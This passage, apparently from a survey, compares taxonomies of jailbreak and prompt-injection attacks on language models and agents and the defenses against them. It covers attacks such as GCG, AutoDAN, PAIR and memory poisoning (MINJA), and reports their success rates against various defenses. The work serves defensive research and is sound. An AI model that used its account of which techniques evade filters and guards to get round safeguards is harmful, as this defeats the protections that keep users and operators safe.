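| AutoDAN (Liu et al.) | Generative | Prompt injection; automated attack |
| GPTFuzzer | Generative | Absent |
| Changed decoding settings | Template | Human red teaming |
| SmoothLLM | Input permutation | External, against gradient-based jailbreaks |
| Llama Guard | Absent | External, against manual jailbreaks |

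### Jailbreak, prompt injection or data poisoning?

Researchers disagree about how jailbreaks relate to prompt injection. *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* (2025) treats jailbreaking as a kind of prompt injection. Vassilev, of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, puts both under one label in a set of slides. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) separates them by the attacker's objective and lists AutoDAN as a jailbreak. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them by where the attack comes from. Under its definition, a jailbreak comes from the user, and an injection arrives through external data such as a web page.

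*SoK: PIAtlas* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) gives the most convincing account of how jailbreaks differ from prompt injection. It defines a jailbreak by its goal and target, as an attempt to get a model to produce content that its safety training taught it to refuse. It defines prompt injection by how it works, as overriding the instructions of an application or user. The two overlap, but neither contains the other. An injection need not break a safety rule, as Charlie's planted product recommendation showed, and a role-play trick on a model with no system prompt is a jailbreak but not an injection, because there are no instructions to override.

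None of these accounts supports putting AutoDAN under prompt injection and PAIR under jailbreaks. If every jailbreak is an injection, both methods are injections. If the attacker's aim or route determines the category, both are jailbreaks, since a user writes to the model in each case to get forbidden content. If the terms overlap, either method can count as both when it overrides a system prompt. Iyer and colleagues avoid the problem by listing GCG and AutoDAN as ways of generating attacks. The output of such a method may be a jailbreak or an injection, depending on how the attacker uses it.

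Jailbreaking is harder to distinguish from data poisoning. Poisoning usually means tampering with data that somebody else will train on, and Vassilev seems to mean this when warning that fine-tuning may be susceptible to it. In Zhan and colleagues' attack on GPT-4, however, the attacker was the customer who supplied the training data. Chowdhury and colleagues call this data poisoning because it works through training, while Yi and colleagues call it a jailbreak because the model stops refusing.

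Chowdhury et al. use the term "data poisoning" loosely in other ways. Their data-poisoning branch includes an attack meant to extract personal information. After fine-tuning on ten examples, GPT-3.5 revealed 650 of 1,000 targeted items, up from none. The branch also includes two papers that propose ways to make fine-tuning safer. A fourth entry, LoFT, fine-tunes a stand-in model to find prompts that will work on the real target. It doesn't change the target's training, and Xu et al. list it as a generative jailbreak.

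Later work has not settled the matter. Iyer and colleagues found 414 types of training-phase attack in the literature but left them out of their taxonomy, reasoning that they require a different threat model. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) lists data poisoning as one of seven families of jailbreak, but its taxonomy covers only attacks made with prompts, so the term presumably means something else there. A company that lets customers fine-tune its models therefore has to look under both jailbreaks and data poisoning to find the relevant attacks.

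## Three later systematizations: main mechanism, several labels, parts of an agent

Three systematizations from 2026 differ in how they classify attacks that fit several categories. Feiyue Xu and colleagues put each attack in one category, based on its main mechanism. Hong, Wu and colleagues, in *Systematizing LLM Prompt Security*, attach every label that applies. Mia, Wu and colleagues, in *Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI*, sort most attacks by the part of an AI agent they target. An agent is a system in which a language model plans a task, uses tools such as a search engine, and often keeps a memory between steps. All three teams also ran experiments, so readers can check how well their categories predict results.

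### One main mechanism

Feiyue Xu et al. divide 34 attacks into seven types.

| Type | Defining feature | Attacks | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob-based | Gradients, output probabilities or classifier scores guide the search | 9 | GCG, AutoDAN (Liu et al.) |
| Strategy-based | People designed the manipulative framing | 8 | ReNeLLM, DrAttack |
| LLM-based | A language model writes and refines the prompt | 6 | PAIR, Tree of Attacks with Pruning |
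| Multi-round | The attack unfolds over several turns | 5 | Crescendo, ActorBreaker |
| Flaw-based | The attack exploits a specific weakness, such as poor handling of some languages | 3 | CipherChat, MultiJail |
| Shuffle-based | Small edits change the surface of the text | 2 | FlipAttack, Best-of-N |
| Template-based | The attack varies complete, ready-made prompts | 1 | GPTFuzzer |

The types are based on different criteria. "Logprob-based" refers to the feedback an attack uses, "LLM-based" to the tool that writes the prompt, and "flaw-based" to the reason the attack works. Many attacks fit more than one type, so many classifications depend on the dominant-mechanism rule. For example, GPTFuzzer and Liu and colleagues' AutoDAN both reword templates with a language model. Feiyue Xu et al. treat AutoDAN's use of output probabilities as decisive, which leaves GPTFuzzer as the only template-based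 attack. Yi et al. had classified both as genetic algorithms, so the newer scheme at least separates two methods that need different access to the model.

The rule includes no test for which mechanism is dominant, and Feiyue Xu et al. classify Andriushchenko and colleagues' random search attack inconsistently. Yi et al. listed this attack as gradient-based. Feiyue Xu et al. list it in their table of attacks as logprob-based and black-box, with help from a substitute model. They describe it as gradient-based and white-box when they discuss its cost, and they group it with strategy-based and multi-round attacks in a summary of their results.

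Separate columns record what access an attack needs and whether it works at the token or prompt level, so its type doesn't have to imply either. GCG and PAL are both logprob-based, but GCG needs white-box access, while PAL optimizes on a substitute model and only queries the real target. AutoDAN counts as both token-level and prompt-level. Like the access columns in Chowdhury et al.'s table, these columns avoid the main problem with Yi et al.'s tree.

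Feiyue Xu et al. want to study failures that come from the model's own behavior, so their scheme has no type for attacks that fine-tune the model or write the start of its answer. Their table also omits attacks that change the decoding settings.

They sort 20 defenses by the stage at which a developer deploys them. Four are pre-filters, which screen the prompt. One strengthens the system prompt, seven fine-tune the model, four intervene while the model generates text, and four are post-filters, which check or revise the answer. Because all five classes are based on deployment stage, they overlap less than the attack types do.

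### Every label that applies

Hong and colleagues collected 272 papers, up to May 2026, and built three linked taxonomies. The attack taxonomy divides attacks first by black-box or white-box access, then by technique. The defense taxonomy separates detection, which flags an attack, from mitigation, which changes the prompt, the model or the answer. The third lists nine kinds of vulnerability, meaning conditions in the model that attacks exploit, such as a tendency to follow any instruction regardless of its source.

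Separating techniques from vulnerabilities solves a problem in Xu et al. (2024), which listed "training gaps" alongside categories based on how an attack is made. CodeChameleon, for example, disguises a request as an encrypted programming task. Hong et al. list encoding as one of its techniques and say it probably exploits two vulnerabilities, weak handling of unusual formats and overreliance on instructions. They add that such labels do not establish a cause.

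Multiple labels also preserve similarities that a single category can hide. PAIR and Tree of Attacks with Pruning, which Peláez-González and colleagues had put in different categories, share the labels for LLM-generated attacks and for collaboration between several models. Tree of Attacks with Pruning has one more label, for heuristic search, because it explores a tree of candidate prompts. Wang and colleagues' 2026 systematization of guardrails also classifies guard systems along several dimensions instead of assigning each to a single category.

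One drawback is that some labels distinguish very little. Of the 16 black-box attacks in Hong et al.'s experiments, 11 carry the label "behavior vulnerabilities". Half of all 20 attacks carry "conditional compliance", which means that the model behaves unsafely only under certain conditions, as it does in almost any jailbreak.

The rule also depends on someone noticing every label that applies. The defenses JailGuard and SmoothLLM both send several variants of a prompt to the model and compare the responses, but Hong et al. give JailGuard two output labels and SmoothLLM a single input label, so the two have no label in common. AutoDAN uses a genetic search but cannot receive the label for heuristic search, which includes genetic algorithms, because that label exists only in the black-box branch and Hong et al. treat AutoDAN as white-box. Its only technique label is therefore "prefix/suffix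 manipulation".

A label can also fit one version of a method and not another. Perplexity filters usually check prompts, but the version that Hong et al. tested scores the model's candidate answers, so they label it output filtering.

### When one method carries a category

Feiyue Xu et al. tested 13 attacks on ten models released between 2023 and 2025. ReNeLLM, a strategy-based attack, had the highest average success rate, at 67%, followed by ActorBreaker, a multi-round attack, at 61%. They conclude that strategy-based and multi-round attacks best combine high success rates with effectiveness across models. But ActorBreaker was the only multi-round attack they tested, and the result for strategy-based attacks depends heavily on ReNeLLM. The four strategy-based attacks average 49%, compared with 45% for the two LLM-based attacks. Without ReNeLLM, the strategy-based average falls to 43%.

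ReNeLLM could easily have gone into the other category, where Luo and Han's scheme puts it. Moving it there puts LLM-based attacks ahead, 52% to 43%. The choice of ReNeLLM's dominant mechanism therefore determines which type of attack looks stronger.

Their defense results have the same weakness. Feiyue Xu et al. conclude that pre-filters work best, but they tested only two, Hidden State Guard and Llama Guard. Hidden State Guard looks for signs of an attack in the model's internal activity. On Llama-3-8B, it stopped 97% of the PAIR attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, while Llama Guard stopped none.

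Hong et al. examined this problem directly in a larger experiment. They tested 20 attacks and nine defenses on 11 models, six accessed through an API (including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4) and five small open models. Not every method works with every kind of access, which left 1,662 combinations of model, attack and defense. They ran the same 100 harmful queries on each combination, and three automatic judges scored the answers. Without any attack, models readily answered half of the queries and answered the rest less often.

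To compare categories, Hong et al. again assigned each attack to one group, since an attack with three labels would otherwise count three times. On the defended API models, attacks that transform the prompt, for example by encoding it, led LLM-assisted attacks by 2.3 percentage points, but without CodeChameleon they trailed by 1.7. On the defended open models, LLM-assisted attacks led the next-best group by 3.9 points, but without GPTFuzzer they trailed by 2.0. Success rates varied far more within groups than between them. On the defended open models, GPTFuzzer succeeded 48% of the time, while PAIR, also an LLM-assisted attack, succeeded 16% of the time.

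One difference between categories remained after every such removal. The small open models often answered a plain harmful request but produced nothing harmful once an attack had encoded the request or split it into pieces. This happened for 24% of queries with prompt transformation and 21% with decomposition, compared with 5% and 4% on the API models. The small models probably could not follow the disguised task, so a low attack success rate in these categories can reflect a model's limited ability rather than its safety.

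Success rates also depended on choices that the categories don't cover. ABJAttack uses a second language model to turn a request into a description of a character. Against Qwen3-8B, it succeeded 27% or 61% of the time, depending on which model wrote the description. How the outputs were judged mattered even more. The HarmBench classifier, which compares an answer with a stated request, flagged 3% to 18% of ABJAttack's outputs when given the original request and 83% to 94% of the same outputs when given the attack prompt.

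### Parts of an agent

Mia et al. searched the literature up to August 2026 and classified 116 attacks and 63 defenses. They sort black-box attacks into five groups by target: the user's input, planning and reasoning, tools, memory, or communication with other agents. A prompt injection counts as a jailbreak only if it bypasses a safety policy, so Charlie's planted product recommendation would not qualify.

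Mia et al. classify white-box attacks by optimization method instead. GCG is gradient-based, AutoDAN is search-based, and attacks that exploit the model's internal features are "representation-aware". Whether an attack's target affects its category therefore depends on the attacker's access to the model. For example, PoEx uses white-box access to make a model write harmful plans for a robot. The main taxonomy classifies it as representation-aware, although a separate table lists its target as planning.

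The boundaries between parts of an agent are also hard to draw. ARCJ plants text in one agent's memory, and the text then spreads to other agents, so it could count as an attack on memory or on communication. Mia et al. classify it under communication, along with PRP, the attack on guard models that Yi et al. describe. They therefore treat a guard model as another agent.

Most of the listed attacks target the user's input. Only two entries target tools, and one of those, AgentHarm, is a benchmark. Only MINJA targets memory. The scheme is useful partly because it shows these gaps, but there are too few examples to show what attacks on tools or memory have in common.

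Mia et al. sort defenses by the layer they protect. Four classes cover the model itself: safety training, input filtering and transformation, controls on internal states and decoding, and checks on the output. Mia et al. place only nine defenses outside these classes. For instance, CaMeL keeps untrusted data from changing what an agent does, and Progent restricts which tools the agent may call. The nine also include AutoDefense because several agents run it together, though Mia et al. acknowledge that it protects the output.

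### Safe answers after unsafe steps

Mia et al. put 16 defenses, all of which protect the model layer, into an agent built from small open models. They tried nine attacks on 50 harmful requests, with Llama-3.1-8B, a 2024 model, writing the final answers. One of the defenses was in-context defense (ICD), which shows the model examples of safe behavior.

| Attack | No defense | ICD | SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
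| GCG | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| ICA (examples of harmful answers) | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Cipher | 40% | 0% | 6% |
| CodeChameleon | 62% | 46% | 60% |
| AutoDAN | 76% | 66% | 48% |

ICD left three attacks with a 0% success rate, but of those, only Cipher had worked much without the defense. ICD reduced AutoDAN's success rate only from 76% to 66%, so a test limited to the first three attacks would have made ICD look far more effective than it was. Another defense, Prompt Guard, stopped all nine attacks but also refused all 250 harmless prompts in a separate test.

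Mia et al. then used AgentHarm tasks to study what an agent does before its final answer. TRACE, an attack on planning, splits a harmful goal into subtasks. It raised the share of unsafe plans from 26% to 91%, but the share of harmful final answers went from 13% to 12%, so checking only the final answers would not have revealed the attack's effect.

The Self-Eval defense eliminated harmful final answers under TRACE, but 94% of plans and 79% of tool interactions were still unsafe. Under MINJA, which plants harmful content in the agent's memory, Self-Eval again eliminated harmful answers, but 96% of memory was unsafe and the agent retrieved the planted content every time. Self-Eval also raised the average time under TRACE from 122 to 503 seconds.

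These figures come from one small agent, with GPT-5-mini as the judge. AgentHarm's tasks are themselves harmful, and 75% of tool interactions were unsafe before any attack or defense, so TRACE did not cause most of that problem. An unsafe plan may do no harm if nobody carries it out, but a tool call can have effects that a later refusal doesn't undo, and planted memories can influence later tasks. Sorting defenses by whether they check the prompt or the answer leaves no category for defenses against either problem. Mia et al. tested none of the nine defenses designed for these other layers, so their results do not show whether such defenses would have done better.

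### What "multi-turn" covers

The label "multi-turn" can refer to different kinds of attack. Crescendo makes its requests gradually more harmful over one conversation. Other attacks spread the harmful intent over turns that each look harmless. Hong et al. separate these two kinds, while Feiyue Xu et al. put all conversational attacks in one type. The distinction matters for defense because a filter that checks one message at a time may catch the later steps of an escalation but has little to detect when every turn looks harmless.

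PAIR also exchanges many messages with its target, and Mia et al. mark it as multi-turn. In Hong et al.'s tests, however, each message started a new conversation with the target, and only the attacker used the earlier replies. Hong et al. therefore include PAIR in their single-turn experiments and leave Crescendo out.

DeepInception, which nests a request inside layers of fiction, has received conflicting labels. Feiyue Xu et al. classify it as multi-round, while Mia et al. classify it as single-turn. Hong et al. tested a version that sends one fixed prompt.

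Mia et al. also mark MINJA as multi-turn, although its turns need not belong to the same conversation. The attacker plants text in memory, and the harm may follow in a later interaction. A defense that reviews the whole current conversation could therefore miss the attack.

### Where the six methods fall

| Method | Feiyue Xu et al. | Hong et al. | Mia et al. |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Logprob-based | Prefix/suffix manipulation; gradient-based optimization | White-box, gradient-based |
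| AutoDAN (Liu et al.) | Logprob-based | Prefix/suffix manipulation | White-box, search-based |
| GPTFuzzer | Template-based | Heuristic search; LLM-generated | Absent |
| Changed decoding settings | Absent | Decoding and sampling exploit | White-box, decoding |
| SmoothLLM | Post-filter | Prompt modification | Input filtering and transformation |
| Llama Guard | Pre-filter | Absent | Output check |

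Attacks that change the decoding settings remain hard to classify. Hong et al. put them in the black-box branch but describe the access they need as gray-box. Mia et al. call them white-box and list their target as "decoding", which is not one of the paper's three white-box groups.

Feiyue Xu et al. place Llama Guard before the model and SmoothLLM after it, while Mia et al. classify SmoothLLM as an input defense and Llama Guard as an output defense. Each placement is defensible, since both defenses can involve prompts as well as answers. A developer who wanted one defense on each side of the model could pick this pair using either scheme, but which defense went on which side would depend on the scheme.
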